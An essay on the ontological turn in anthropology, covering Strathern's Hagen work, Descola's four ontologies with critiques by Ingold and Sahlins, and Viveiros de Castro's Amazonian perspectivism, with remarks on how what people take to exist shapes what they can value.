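# The ontological turn in anthropology and the translation of values between worlds

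## From many cultures to many worlds

The ontological turn is a movement in social and cultural anthropology. Its proponents hold that deeply different peoples differ in what exists for them, not only in what they believe about a shared world. The movement grew out of fieldwork in places such as New Guinea and Amazonia. It got its name in the 2000s, and by 2013 sessions on it were filling the largest rooms at anthropology conferences. Anthropologists still disagree about how literally to take its claims.

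### One nature, many cultures

The ontological turn opposes a view that most educated people take for granted. In this view, natural scientists study a nature that is the same everywhere, while anthropologists describe how culture varies from place to place. Heywood (2017), in *Ontological turn, the*, an entry in an encyclopedia of anthropology, compares this to the ordinary idea of translation. What English speakers call earth, Italians call *terra* and Croatians *zemlja*. Each word has its own associations, but all three refer to the same stuff. The familiar kind of cultural relativism treats whole ways of life as translation treats these words, so that there are many worldviews but only one world.

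This view is generous in that it lets an anthropologist describe a people's ideas without ranking them. But taking it also means assuming from the start that the anthropologist knows what nature is like, while the people under study have only a perspective on it.

Calling someone else's statement a "belief" while treating one's own as knowledge marks theirs as mistaken without arguing that it is. Suppose a woman points to a tree and tells a visiting anthropologist that it is a spirit. The anthropologist writes down that she believes the tree is a spirit, but as Heywood points out, to her it is a fact. The anthropologist does not claim to *believe* that it is a tree, because the anthropologist knows it is. Respecting her belief does not help much, since respect for an idea one thinks is false is hard to distinguish from toleration, and people often want more than to be tolerated.

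This complaint is older than the ontological turn. The Oxford anthropologist Rodney Needham wrote a book on the word "belief" in 1972. The Gibbons Institute's *‘Belief’ Is a Big Word* quotes his remark that his colleagues seemed to find the word no more ambiguous than "spear" or "cow".

Some anthropologists defend the word "belief". The British anthropologist Edmund Leach held that "members of the tribe believe" describes only a public orthodoxy, not what any member privately thinks. *Does Marilyn Strathern Argue that the Concept of Nature Is a Social Construction?* (Edward 2016) retells his example of an English bride who speaks the words of the Church of England service and may be an atheist. A cognitive anthropologist writing for the Social Science Research Council accepts that Western assumptions about religious belief apply poorly elsewhere, since people in Japan can take part in rites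 for the *kami*, the spirits of Shinto, without much commitment to their existence. But it does not follow, the anthropologist argues, that there is no such psychological state as believing. Both points seem right, and they justify careful use of the word, but they don't justify writing "belief" about spirits and "knowledge" about trees.

Proponents of the turn say the anthropologist should stop asking why the woman believes her statement and ask instead how the anthropologist's own ideas of trees and spirits would have to change for it to make sense. That is a question about what things are, which is why the movement borrowed the word "ontology" from philosophy.

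### Three uses of "ontology"

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Philosophers ask whether numbers, minds or moral facts exist besides physical objects, and "an ontology" is someone's answer. They usually assume that one answer is correct.

Computer scientists use "ontology" in a more modest sense, for a formal list of the categories and relations that a body of data may contain. A medical ontology might have the categories patient, drug and dose, and a relation "takes" that links patients to drugs and doses. The designer picks whatever categories are useful, and nobody has to believe that the list is true of the universe.

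Anthropologists took the word "ontology" from philosophy and made it plural. In *The Politics of Ontology*, Holbraad, Pedersen and Viveiros de Castro (2013) contrast the philosophical search for a single truth about how things are with an anthropological interest in the many forms of existence that people enact in practice. For example, someone who leaves food at the foot of a tree takes for granted a being that can receive it, whether or not she could state a theory of such beings.

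Here "ontology" means an account of what kinds of things exist. A people's ontology is the set of beings and relations that its practices take for granted. The definition leaves open whether that ontology is right.

### The problem in Hagen

The neatest argument for this change is still "No Nature, No Culture", a 1980 essay by the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who worked around Mount Hagen in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Hageners have two terms that translate roughly as "wild" and "domestic", and Strathern argued against reading them as "nature" and "culture". In the Western contrast, nature is raw material that stays the same, and culture is what people make of it. She did not find that idea, or any rough equivalent, in the way Hageners described their world.

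This finding is hard to state in anthropology's usual form, as a difference between cultures. As Heywood observes, the sentence "In Hagen culture, there is no concept of culture" uses the concept of culture to account for that concept's absence. It restates the difference between Hageners and Westerners without explaining it. "Hageners see nature differently" has the same problem, because Hageners do not have nature in the sense of something that is there for people to see in various ways. If the contrast between nature and culture is local, it is hard to say what it is local to without using the contrast again.

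This proves less than some readers have concluded, partly because Strathern's evidence concerns what Hageners say and do in public. Like Leach, she declines to make statements about what people privately think. Edward sets out the argument that people are tempted to build on her essay: Hageners do not use the concept of nature, so they lack it, so it is not innate in human beings. The step from not using the concept to lacking it already goes beyond what she claims.

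The cultural relativist can also reply that people can have things for which they have no concept. Speakers who have never heard of grammar still speak grammatically, and a linguist may say so. In the same way, Hageners might have a culture without having the idea of one. The anthropologist would then be claiming that the Western account of human difference is more accurate than the Hagen one. Heywood accepts that this position is possible but explains that many anthropologists find it hard to accept, because they began to talk of culture to do justice to other people's ideas, and here they would be using it to overrule those ideas before the description has begun. So Strathern's problem is not quite a contradiction, but it is a difficulty for anyone who wants to describe a people in terms that the people could recognise, as anthropologists have aimed to do for about a century.

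### From Wagner to Chicago

The American anthropologist Roy Wagner had been working along similar lines to Strathern. In *The Invention of Culture* (1975), he wrote about his time with the Daribi, also of New Guinea, and how he and they tried to make sense of each other. "Their misunderstanding of me was not the same as my misunderstanding of them," he wrote. The Daribi were also doing a kind of anthropology, but he and they were puzzled by different contrasts between their ways of life.

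The French sociologist Bruno Latour applied the question to Europe in *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991). He argued that social scientists should not decide beforehand which things belong to nature and which to society, because people arrive at that division through long dealings with objects and with one another. He called this sorting "purification". If he is right, the line between nature and culture needs explaining in Europe as much as in Hagen.

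During the 1990s, Philippe Descola and Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, two anthropologists who had done fieldwork in Amazonia, published accounts of peoples there who treat animals as persons. Descola later sorted the world's ways of relating humans to other beings into four ontologies. Viveiros de Castro reversed the old formula, arguing that in the thought of these peoples, humans and animals see in the same way but see different worlds because their bodies differ.

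The name "ontological turn" came later than most of the ideas. Petrović-Šteger (2017), in *Ontološki obrat v antropologiji*, recalls first hearing it in October 2004, at a Cambridge conference called Thinking Through Things. The organisers, Amiria Henare, Martin Holbraad and Sari Wastell, gathered Wagner, Strathern, Latour, Descola, Viveiros de Castro and others under what she calls a conceptual umbrella. The lineage is therefore partly a reconstruction. Holbraad and Pedersen, in *The Ontological Turn* (2017), trace it through three national traditions, with Wagner representing the American, Strathern the British and Viveiros de Castro, who is Brazilian, the French. They say the turn takes further a habit that anthropologists have had since Marcel Mauss wrote about Maori gifts that contain the spirit of the giver, and deny that it is a break with the past.

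Many anthropologists suspected that little had changed except the vocabulary. In 2008 a debating group in Manchester considered the motion that ontology is just another word for culture and rejected it by 39 votes to 19.

The wider discipline took notice in November 2013, at the annual meeting of the American Anthropological Association in Chicago, where Holbraad and Morten Axel Pedersen had organised a roundtable with Viveiros de Castro on the politics of ontology. Petrović-Šteger spoke to Pedersen the day before and found him nervous about the size of the hall. On the day it was full, and the technicians opened all the doors so that people could follow from outside. A session on French philosophical anthropology, with Latour and Descola, filled an even bigger room; Fischer (2014), who was a discussant there, dates it to 23 November. The introduction to *The Politics of Ontology*, the published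 statements from the roundtable, records that the organisers had asked the speakers, among other things, whether the turn opens up new kinds of progressive politics or is a "closet-culturalist" return to the old habit of giving each people a fixed essence. Over the following months, sceptics asked on blogs and in journals what was supposed to be new, and why the writing had to be so hard to read.

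### One strong claim and two weaker ones

Some of the heat comes from the fact that "ontological turn" covers at least three claims, and people on both sides slide between them.

The strong claim is that there are many worlds. On this view, the tree really is a spirit in the woman's world but not in the anthropologist's, and there is no further fact about which of them is right.

A weaker claim is that peoples sort beings differently. The woman's people detect something in trees that they also detect in one another, so they group trees with humans where the anthropologist would separate them. Descola takes a position close to this in *Modes of being and forms of predication* (2014). He describes nature and culture as one way of dividing up what there is, devised by the moderns, and says that other civilisations have divided it differently. He would dislike the word "weaker", because he denies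 that these are mere worldviews. He calls them "styles of worlding", since in his account the sorting happens at a more basic level than opinion. But someone could accept everything he reports about how people sort beings and still think there is one world, which some people sort better than others.

The other weaker claim is that analysts should let what they find in the field change the concepts they use to describe it. Holbraad and Pedersen insist that they mean only this. They write that the turn is a matter of method and is "decidedly not concerned" with what the world is really like. An anthropologist who follows this advice reworks "tree", "spirit" or even "is" until the woman's statement no longer looks like an elementary mistake, but does not have to conclude that the tree is a spirit.

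It is hard to say who holds the strong claim. Heywood introduces the turn as the proposal that worlds may vary as well as worldviews, but a few pages later insists that nobody thinks Amazonians live in a separate universe or that crossing a border puts a traveller in another reality. Petrović-Šteger sees a retreat, because she reads the book that came out of the Cambridge conference as tying different ontologies to different places, and the talk of method alone as a later revision. Heywood thinks the book's editors offered a method from the start.

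Part of the difficulty is the word "world", which Pina-Cabral (2014), in *World*, complains that anthropologists use as if its meaning were obvious, when it covers very different things. If a world is something like a way of life ("the world of medieval monks"), there are clearly many, but if it is everything there is, the strong claim becomes much harder even to state. *Practical Ontologies*, one of the Chicago statements, finds a similar split over what is supposed to vary. Viveiros de Castro looks for explanations in people's presuppositions about what exists, whereas the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering thinks the world itself changes as humans and other agents act on it. The statement suggests that the attention to presuppositions is why critics keep accusing anthropologists of having renamed culture.

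The three claims also require different kinds of evidence. Fieldworkers and psychologists can investigate empirically whether people sort beings differently. The advice about concepts is only as good as the descriptions it yields. But it is unclear what fieldwork could establish that there are many worlds, since any report of deep disagreement is also consistent with people disagreeing deeply about a single world. An argument for the strong claim therefore has to be at least partly philosophical.

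### What there is and what people can value

This matters outside anthropology because many people around the world believe in spirits in nature. *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage et al., 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of more than 50,000 adults. Across the 35 countries where interviewers asked the question, a median of 56% said that there can be "spirits or spiritual energies" in natural things like a mountain, a river or a tree. The country figures, in the study's chapter *God, spirits and the natural world*, range from 87% in Ghana to 28% in Israel, with India at 79%, the United States at 48%, and Japan, where more than half of adults have no religious affiliation, at 56%. A median of 38% said that the spirits of ancestors can help or harm them, ranging from 18% in Malaysia to 79% in South Africa.

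The survey's phrase "spirits or spiritual energies" is broad enough to cover both a herder who makes offerings to a mountain and a hiker who feels something in a forest. The interviewers also asked people what they "believe", a word Needham distrusted. The survey does show that a great many people, in rich and poor countries alike, would not agree that a mountain is only rock, but it cannot show how many live with mountains as neighbours.

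What a mountain is limits how people can care about it. If it has intentions, people can offend it, owe it a gift or ask its permission. If it is rock, they can value the ore or the view, and they can consider the feelings of those who think otherwise, but they cannot wrong the mountain. An official who writes that the local people believe the mountain is alive, and that the mining company will respect this belief, has considered the people's feelings but not the mountain itself. Ancestors raise the same difficulty. Someone who wants their dead grandmother to be at peace wants something for her, but according to many accounts of what exists, she no longer does. Anyone who tries to use a single vocabulary to describe what different people value will face this problem, including those who propose that an AI system should do it in terms of one physical model of the world.

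The disagreement often stays hidden, because people who differ about what a thing is can still agree on what to do with it. The woman who knows the tree to be a spirit and a conservationist who knows it to be a fine old oak will both oppose felling it. If a developer then offers to plant a hundred oaks somewhere else, the conservationist may well accept, but the offer gives the woman nothing if the spirit is this tree.

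## Descola's four ways of sorting what exists

Philippe Descola has made probably the most systematic attempt to say how peoples differ in what exists for them. He trained as a philosopher in France before he turned to fieldwork, and his method reflects that training. He starts from a comparison that he thinks every human being makes, works out the possible results, and then looks for peoples who have arrived at each. He calls the four results animism, totemism, analogism and naturalism, using his own definitions of these terms, most of which predate him.

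### The theory he gave up

Descola went to the Ecuadorian Amazon as a student of Claude Lévi-Strauss, then the dominant French anthropologist, to study how the Achuar people dealt with nature. In *Être au monde* (Descola and Ingold, 2014), a discussion with the British anthropologist Tim Ingold, he recalls that after a few months he could no longer describe the Achuar as a society adapting to an environment. They credited plants and animals with souls and treated them as persons in everyday life.

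Lévi-Strauss argued that groups who take animals as totems use the differences between species as a model for their own divisions, so that the eagle clan stands to the bear clan as eagles stand to bears. The Achuar did not do this, so Descola reversed the theory. He proposed that peoples like the Achuar use society to think about nature, by extending their rules for dealing with one another to monkeys and garden plants, and he called this animism.

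In *Beyond Nature and Culture*, his 2005 British Academy lecture, Descola (2006) admits that this was a mistake. People can extend society to nature only if they distinguish the two, and the Achuar do not. Ingold and Viveiros de Castro were among the critics who pointed this out. Descola took longer to see a second mistake. Like most anthropologists since the sociologist Émile Durkheim, he had used people's institutions to explain what they take other beings to be. But an Achuar man cannot treat a monkey as a brother-in-law unless he already takes it to be the sort of being that can have in-laws. Descola therefore reversed the explanation, and now starts from the properties that people ascribe to beings and tries to work out which relations and institutions those properties allow.

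### Four possible answers

Someone who knew nothing about the world and came across something else, human or not, could compare it only with himself. Descola draws here on Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. Husserl held that a person who sets aside everything he has learned from others still has two resources, his body and his awareness. Descola calls them physicality and interiority. Physicality covers bodily form and the processes of perceiving and acting, while interiority covers intention, feeling, self-awareness and the capacity to dream.

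So this imaginary person can ask whether the thing has an inner life like his, and whether it has a body like his. These two yes-or-no questions give four combinations of answers.

| | Similar physicality | Different physicality |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar interiority** | Totemism | Animism |
| **Different interiority** | Naturalism | Analogism |

Descola defends the starting point by saying that no known people has thought of an ordinary living person as a mind without a body, or as a body without a mind, at least until some materialist philosophers of the late twentieth century. He adds that, according to developmental psychologists, humans are probably born aware of the difference between the two. He claims no justification for the thought experiment itself except that it is fruitful, so the scheme has to be judged by how well it describes actual peoples. In a lecture of January 2023,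 printed in *An exchange between Philippe Descola and Bruno Karsenti*, he calls the starting point a "hypothetical invariant". He considers it no more and no less plausible than the exchange of women between groups, from which Lévi-Strauss had derived the world's systems of marriage.

The derivation is also a little less tidy than the table, because Descola deduces the four cells but relies partly on observation to fill them. Someone who found both similarities everywhere would conclude that the whole cosmos is like him, but the peoples whom Descola calls totemists think this only about members of their own class. In *Anthropological Cosmochemistry*, a long and sympathetic review, Scott (2014) asks where the grid could fit a people who did find both similarities throughout the cosmos, and there seems to be no place for them. The restriction to classes comes from what ethnographers reported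 in Australia and can't be deduced from the two questions. Similarly, the naturalist finds no inner life in a stone, rather than a different one.

Descola thinks any human can make all four kinds of inference. People in modern cities who consult horoscopes, for example, are reasoning as analogists. The dominant kind varies by time and place.

### Animism among the Achuar

For the Achuar, garden plants are the children of the women who tend them, and game animals are the brothers-in-law of the men who hunt them. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins explains the hunter's kinship with game in his foreword to *Beyond Nature and Culture* (Descola, 2013). A brother-in-law is an outsider on whom a man depends for something vital, so he has to stay on good terms with him. The hunter cajoles the animal, makes promises to it and even seduces it. He gets only its flesh, and if he behaves respectfully,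 he preserves its soul, so the animal can give birth to another of its kind.

In an animist world, persons of all species have the same sort of soul and differ in their bodies, which people often describe as clothing that the wearer can take off. Peccaries (a kind of wild pig) and toucans form tribes of their own, with chiefs, shamans and marriage rules. Bodies differ in shape and habits more than in substance, because the forest's inhabitants eat one another and the same flesh keeps circulating. People therefore have taboos against eating certain animals so as not to take on their features or behaviour, but worry little about mixing incompatible substances.

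So an Achuar hunter can wrong a monkey by treating it as no decent man would treat his wife's brother, but killing it is not in itself a wrong. He has to protect his relationship with the monkey as an in-law, so a well-meaning outsider who offered him farmed chicken in exchange for giving up the hunt would be replacing only the meat.

The relationship must also be mutual. In the manuscript of his lecture, Descola argues that a monkey whom the Achuar treat as a brother-in-law must see them as human too, since there would be no point in observing the courtesies with a monkey that saw them as jaguars. He disagrees here with Viveiros de Castro, who considers it typical of Amazonian thought that animals see humans as something other than human. Descola regards this idea as a special development of animism and says it is conspicuously absent among the Achuar.

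### Totemism among the Nungar

The Nungar of south-western Australia divided themselves into two halves, *maarnetj* and *waardar*. The first word means "the catcher" and also names the white cockatoo, and the second means "the watcher" and also names the crow. Descola, who relies here on C. G. von Brandenstein's studies of Australian totem terms, thinks the Nungar started with these two characters, and that each bird was the best example of one, rather than starting with the birds and naming the groups after them.

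People of the catcher half supposedly had light-brown skin, round faces, curly hair and a passionate, impulsive temper, while people of the watcher half were supposedly dark, hairy and stocky, with small hands and feet, and were vindictive and secretive. Each half also included other species. Eagles, pelicans, snakes, mosquitoes and whales all belonged with the cockatoo, a grouping that doesn't follow zoological classification. This is why Lévi-Strauss's theory fits Australia badly. If the clans were using the differences between species to mark the differences between people, they would have to keep species and people separate, but the Nungar put both into the same class. When two early ethnographers showed an Aranda man of the kangaroo totem a photograph of himself, he said that it was exactly like him, and that so was a kangaroo.

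In Aboriginal Australia generally, the members of a class get their shared nature from a place. Beings of the Dreamtime, the period in which the world took shape, travelled across the land and left stocks of souls at particular sites. Scott explains that there were souls for plants, animals and humans, and that each new member of the class receives one from its stock. For members of the class, caring for their country is much the same as caring for their own kind, so their strongest obligations are presumably to these sites. A mining company that destroyed one would be damaging the source of people as well as of kangaroos, and could not make up for this by protecting kangaroos somewhere else.

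### Analogism in China and medieval Europe

Analogists begin from the opposite impression, that each thing differs from every other both inside and out. Chinese thinkers spoke of the ten thousand essences. Medieval and Renaissance Europeans ranked all beings on a Great Chain that descended in tiny steps. Descola also finds analogism in West Africa, Mexico, the Andes and parts of Asia.

Analogists couldn't live in a world of so many separate pieces without finding resemblances that connect them. Sahlins gives the example of Europeans who treated migraine with walnuts because a walnut looks like a brain, and they took the likeness as a sign from God. Someone who believes that everything is separate has good reason to search for hidden links, especially when ill, even if those links can look arbitrary to an outsider. Analogists also see a person as a bundle of parts, often including several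 souls, which must stay in the right arrangement for the person to be healthy. So Chinese physicians, and European ones in the tradition of Galen, paid close attention to which substances their patients mixed, a very different concern from that of an Achuar who refuses a certain meat.

Things are usually ordered by rank. Among the Tzotzil and Tzeltal, Maya peoples of Chiapas in Mexico, each "elder" mountain is paired with a "younger" one beside it, and caves, fountains and the statues of saints in the village church are paired in the same way. Villages are divided into sections that control the land and include both humans and non-humans. In a world like this, what people owe depends on their position, and they can do harm by upsetting an arrangement even when no individual being has a complaint. Descola remarks that the half of the East exists only because it complements the half of the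 West. People therefore cannot make up for losing one part by enlarging another.

### Naturalism in the modern West

Most readers of Descola will recognise themselves in his fourth type. Since about the seventeenth century, educated Europeans have held that human bodies obey the same physical laws as everything else, and Charles Darwin added that humans share ancestors with other animals. These Europeans have set humans apart by something inward, which they have called the soul, reason, language or moral conscience. They also distinguish human groups from one another by an inward difference, which they call culture.

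Descola connects this to morality. If moral dignity depends on having the right sort of inner life and only humans have it, then only humans can hold a claim on anyone. He quotes Thomas Hobbes, who allowed "no covenant with beasts". Naturalists may still protect a forest for people's sake, but they owe the forest itself nothing. When they want to say that an animal matters for its own sake, they usually try to show that it can suffer or think, which amounts to moving it to the human side of the line.

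It is less clear how many modern people fit this description. Descola asks whether his readers are ready to accept that some animals have an inner life comparable to theirs, and says that this would open a considerable breach in the "citadel of naturalism". Ingold (2016), in *A Naturalist Abroad in the Museum of Ontology*, finds this surprising. Darwin credited even earthworms with some intelligence, and the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan thought that beavers worked from a picture of the dam in their minds. Both men were naturalists in the ordinary sense, but by Descola's definition they were already moving away from naturalism, as is anyone today who thinks that a chimpanzee has a mind.

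### Worlds and worldviews

Descola refuses to call these four types worldviews. In a reply to critics, which *Provincializing Nature* (Barroso 2024) quotes at length, he explains why with the example of a beech tree. He argues that the term "worldviews" implies that the beech has fixed properties and that each culture sees it in its own way. Descola thinks people encounter a mass of clues rather than a ready-made beech, and that which clues they notice depends on what they have learned since childhood to expect of things. A person who has learned to look for intentions in plants notices clues that a forester misses, and vice versa. Descola concludes that the two see different things, rather than the same thing differently. Quarks are not part of an Achuar hunter's world, because no one can detect them without elaborate machinery, but Descola adds that this does not mean they do not exist.

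This supports his position less than it seems to. He says that people see different things because they detect dissimilar qualities "in the same object". That assumes they share an object, which is all that a believer in a single world needs. The remark about quarks supports the same conclusion.

Descola is more convincing when he denies that the difference is one of opinion. An Achuar man who has been reading the moods of monkeys since he was a boy noticed those moods first, rather than starting with a zoologist's idea of a monkey and adding a theory about its soul. If that is right, it explains why telling him the zoological facts would probably not change his mind, and why he might find it hard to say what he values without mentioning the moods.

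### Ingold's chest of drawers

Ingold thinks the whole scheme rests on naturalism. He compares Descola's book to a fine old chest in a museum. One drawer holds the drums and feathers of shamans, another holds bones and engraved pieces of wood, and a third holds instruments for astrology and divination. The last drawer, which belongs to naturalism, holds a pile of papers with the plans for building the chest.

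The argument behind the image is that Descola already thinks as modern Europeans do when he separates an inner consciousness from a physical body and then asks how that consciousness sorts the things outside it. He supports the separation with psychology, a natural science. Some three hundred pages into the book, he concedes that his own starting point lies in "the familiar soil of naturalism".

Ingold also thinks that separating interiority from physicality distorts the account of animism. In his view, what ethnographers have translated as "soul" is the movement of life itself, not a thing inside a body, and it can no more be separated from the body than an eddy can from the water of a stream. If he is right, animists do not attribute a similar interiority and a different physicality to nonhumans, because they do not distinguish between the two.

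In *Biolatry*, Descola (2016) grants that people may well *experience* spirits much as Ingold says, as fleeting presences that never come back in quite the same form. But an ethnographer can record only what people say and do, not their immediate experience, and when people speak in general terms about what a person is, they often divide it in two. Descola fairly objects that Ingold himself wrote in 1998 that the peoples of the far north always recognise an inner, vital part and an outer bodily covering. He also accuses Ingold of confusing two meanings of "naturalism". Ingold means the view that minds form pictures of an outside world, while Descola means a view about which beings have minds like ours. A scholar could hold the first view and still describe animists accurately.

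That seems enough to answer the charge of circularity. A scheme can come from one tradition and still describe others correctly, and the way to refute it is to find a people it describes incorrectly.

Ingold's questions about the words "similar" and "different" are harder to answer. Descola says that naturalists find physical similarity everywhere, even though they believe in a vast number of species with very different bodies, because they think all bodies consist of the same matter. But he also says that animists don't distinguish bodies by substance either, since flesh circulates from one eater to the next. A zoologist and an Achuar hunter could therefore agree that a monkey's body consists of the same stuff as a human's but has a different build. They end up in opposite columns of the table because Descola looks at substance when he classifies the zoologist and at form when he classifies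 the hunter. The other axis does not have this problem, because the two plainly disagree about the monkey's inner life, and whether anyone can owe the monkey respect depends on that inner life.

In his 2023 lecture, Descola is more modest about how neutral a scheme like his can be. He calls the effort to put Western and other ways of thinking on an equal footing "symmetrisation", and says anthropologists have attempted it in three ways. Some take a local idea, such as *taboo* or Viveiros de Castro's perspectivism, and apply it far beyond the place it came from. Others write up what a people says as if it were a philosophical doctrine. Placide Tempels, a missionary, did this in *Bantu Philosophy* (1945), and the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji complained that such books were a pretext for learned discussions among Europeans. Descola himself treats all the systems, including Western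 metaphysics, as variants of one another, with none as the original.

He now says that all three remain incomplete. His own requires a general knowledge of other people's institutions. He thinks only the West has gathered this knowledge, and the wish to collect it was Western too. This concedes a good part of what Ingold was saying, since people raised in one of the four ontologies drew up the table, even if all four have equal standing in it.

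### Sahlins's two types

Sahlins admired the book enough to write its foreword, but he does not think its four ontologies have equal standing. In *On the ontological scheme of Beyond nature and culture*, he accepts that the four patterns exist but argues that three of them are forms of a broader animism, because totemists and analogists, like animists, find something human in the beings around them. On his reading, what Descola calls animism is the communal form, totemism is a form divided into segments, and analogism is a form arranged in ranks. The three often occur together in one society. That leaves two basic types, naturalism and this broader animism, and Sahlins adds that treating things as human is the default for modern Westerners as well.

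Descola had himself said that the patterns occur together, so that point is not a problem for him. Sahlins's claim about common humanity, however, conflicts with what Descola says about Australia. In the 2005 lecture, Descola holds that animists model other beings on humans, whereas a Nungar man and a cockatoo get their shared qualities from the Dreamtime beings, who existed before both. If Descola is right, it is misleading to say that totemists find humanity in the cockatoo, since the qualities they find in it and in themselves are older than either. Sahlins's reading seems more natural for a Maya village where the mountains are elder and younger, like siblings.

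Whichever view is right, animists, totemists and analogists can all have obligations that involve non-humans and do not depend on human interests, while on Descola's account naturalists cannot. But these obligations differ. An animist can apologise to an offended in-law, but it is not clear to whom a totemist would apologise for a ruined site, or an analogist for a cosmos out of order.

### Models or habits of mind

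Another objection is that Descola turns cultural differences into fixed essences. Holbraad and Pedersen, whose own version of the turn is about method, say that he treats ontologies as objects an anthropologist could find in the world. Barroso, a phenomenologist, defends him by pointing out that nobody is born an animist or a naturalist. People acquire a style of noticing as they grow up, which Barroso thinks is hardly an essence. He does admit that "interiority" and "physicality" carry many assumptions from the European division of mind and body, and he prefers to speak of two interwoven layers of everyone's bodily experience. He also argues that the different styles must share at least a minimal common world, because otherwise no anthropologist could compare them.

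Ingold makes the complaint more sharply, arguing that anthropologists watch what people do, summarize it in a model, and then place the model in those people's heads as the hidden cause of their actions. Descola replies that the four types are primarily tools in the analyst's mind, which help to show why some institutions go together and others do not. He also hypothesizes that the types may correspond to habits of inference that people pick up as children, when those around them encourage some conclusions and discourage others. He leaves the job of proving this to psychologists and asks readers to judge the scheme by whether it helps anthropologists understand what they find.

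The request is reasonable, but it leaves Descola in an awkward position. If the types are only tools, they may sort institutions well and still tell us nothing about what an Achuar man sees when he looks at a monkey, and the argument that people see different things loses its support. If the types are real habits of mind, he has to accept experiments on how people reason about animals and spirits as a test of them. Even if the results supported him, they would only show what is usual among a people. Since anyone can make all four kinds of inference, knowing that a man is Achuar does not settle what he takes a particular monkey to be, or what he thinks he owes it.

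## Viveiros de Castro: one way of seeing, many worlds

While Descola asks what people take animals to be, Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, of the National Museum in Rio de Janeiro, asks how animals see the world according to Amazonian peoples. Ethnographers of Amazonia had recorded many answers, usually in passing. Their hosts told them that jaguars see blood as manioc (cassava) beer, vultures see the maggots in rotting meat as grilled fish, and tapirs see a muddy salt lick as their big ceremonial house. Viveiros de Castro argued that one theory lay behind all these remarks. He called it perspectivism and set it out for English-speaking readers in 1998 in *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism*.

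The theory starts from myths in which animals used to be human. The Campa of Peru, for instance, tell how the first people turned one by one into animals, plants and stars, and regard themselves as descendants of those who did not change. Viveiros de Castro (2004), in *Exchanging Perspectives*, contrasts the evolutionary story, in which humans were once animals and underneath still are, with the view of many Amazonians that animals were once human and underneath still are. In this view, animals at home in their villages see their own claws and feathers as tools and ornaments.

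### One concept, many referents

In this theory every person, of whatever species, has the same sort of soul, and with the soul comes the same set of concepts. A jaguar has the concept of beer and applies it to the proper drink of jaguar people. What varies is the thing that the concept picks out, and this depends on the body. The relation works like a mathematical function that takes a concept and a kind of body, and gives the thing to which the concept refers for a being with that body:

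R(concept, body) = referent

So R(beer, human) is manioc beer, and R(beer, jaguar) is what humans call blood. Viveiros de Castro (2004) writes of "a single meaning and multiple referents" in *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation*, though he does not use function notation. He and the ethnographers he cites give many other cases.

| Concept | Whose concept | What humans call the referent |
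|---|---|---|
| Manioc beer | Jaguars | Blood |
| Grilled fish | Vultures | Maggots in rotten meat |
| Ceremonial house | Tapirs | A muddy salt-lick |
| Hammock | Tapirs | Mud |
| Fish | The dead | Crickets |
| Rotting corpse | The dead | Soaking manioc |

Modern Westerners assume one nature and many cultures. On his account, these Amazonians assume one culture, since everyone lives in a village and drinks beer, but as many natures as there are kinds of body. He calls this multinaturalism. He uses "body" to mean a creature's habits and capacities rather than its anatomy. These include what it eats, how it moves and communicates, and whether it lives alone or in company. Something that looks human may therefore have a jaguar's body.

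An odd consequence is that all species have the same values. In a myth of the Matsiguenga of Peru, analysed by the French anthropologist France-Marie Renard-Casevitz, travellers come to villages where their hosts eat snakes, bats and balls of fire, and call them fish, agouti (a large rodent) and macaw. She points out that the hosts' tastes are not barbarous, since they like and refuse the same things as the Matsiguenga. As Viveiros de Castro puts it, everybody eats fish and nobody eats snake. A jaguar and a hunter would therefore agree, in words, about everything worth having, but the hunter would still be horrified by the drink the jaguar served him.

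The anthropologist Kaj Århem described this as relativism. He wrote that for the Makuna of north-western Amazonia, every perspective is equally valid and no correct representation of the world exists. In *The Relative Native*, a collection that includes his 1998 Cambridge lectures on perspectivism, Viveiros de Castro (2015) says he thinks the Makuna would disagree. For humans there is one correct way to see maggots, and anyone who starts to see them as grilled fish is in danger, because vultures may have stolen his soul and he may be dying. Only shamans can take up another species' point of view and come back to describe it.

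### The thing in the gourd

In a stock philosophical example, people once used the names "morning star" and "evening star" without knowing that both referred to Venus. The two concepts have one referent, which a translator has to find. Perspectivism has the opposite problem, because the jaguar and the human use the same word and the translator has to notice that they are talking about two different things.

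That is why Viveiros de Castro objects to a sentence by Gerald Weiss, the ethnographer of the Campa. Weiss wrote that in the Campa world "different kinds of beings see the same things differently". In the Cambridge lectures, Viveiros de Castro asks for whom, and for which species, these things are the same. He thinks Weiss has assumed a neutral thing that each species sees in its own way. He says the sentence is true, but only as a consequence of a more basic fact, that different beings see different things in the same way.

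It is hard to see why either of these facts would be more basic than the other. If the body is held fixed, R also runs backwards, from a thing to the concept that applies to it. For a jaguar, the red liquid comes under "beer", and for a human it comes under "blood", which is exactly what Weiss said. The two sentences carry the same information, provided that the same thing can be said to appear for both bodies. The table above relies on this whenever it gives a human name for what the jaguar drinks. Without the column of human names, there would only be jaguars who drink beer and humans who drink beer, and no reason to say that their worlds differ. So the function does seem to reintroduce the neutral thing.

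Viveiros de Castro has two answers. One is that words like "fish" work in Amazonia as kinship terms do elsewhere. His sister Isabel has a son, Miguel, who really is her son and his nephew, whatever anyone's opinion. In the same way, crickets really are the fish *of* the dead, rather than fish in the opinion of the dead. This shows well that perspectives are not opinions. But it doesn't remove the shared thing, because Miguel is one boy, and his mother and his uncle can both measure his height. Viveiros de Castro then asks readers to imagine a world in which every substance is like this and nothing exists apart from its relations. He offers this as a supposition and does not quote any Amazonian who holds it.

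His other answer comes from *Métaphysiques cannibales* (2009), which Dierickx quotes in *Penser avec l'autre*. Nobody drinks the drink-in-itself, he writes. One is either in the blood or in the beer, though every beer has an aftertaste of blood. He plausibly denies that anyone can describe the liquid from no point of view. Similarly, a dictionary can translate between two languages without a third, neutral language.

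Matching what humans see with what another species sees still requires something that both views share. Marie-Françoise Guédon reports that among the Tsimshian of the north-west coast of North America, a hunter who shoots a sea lion is a supernatural being from the sea lions' point of view. They see a relative who has fallen ill from a spirit's arrow and needs a sea lion shaman. Guédon can match the illness with the hunter's shot only because they are the same event. Many Amazonian myths tell of a man lost in the forest who reaches a strange village, gladly accepts a gourd of beer and finds human blood in it. He is horrified because the blood is in the same gourd he was offered as beer.

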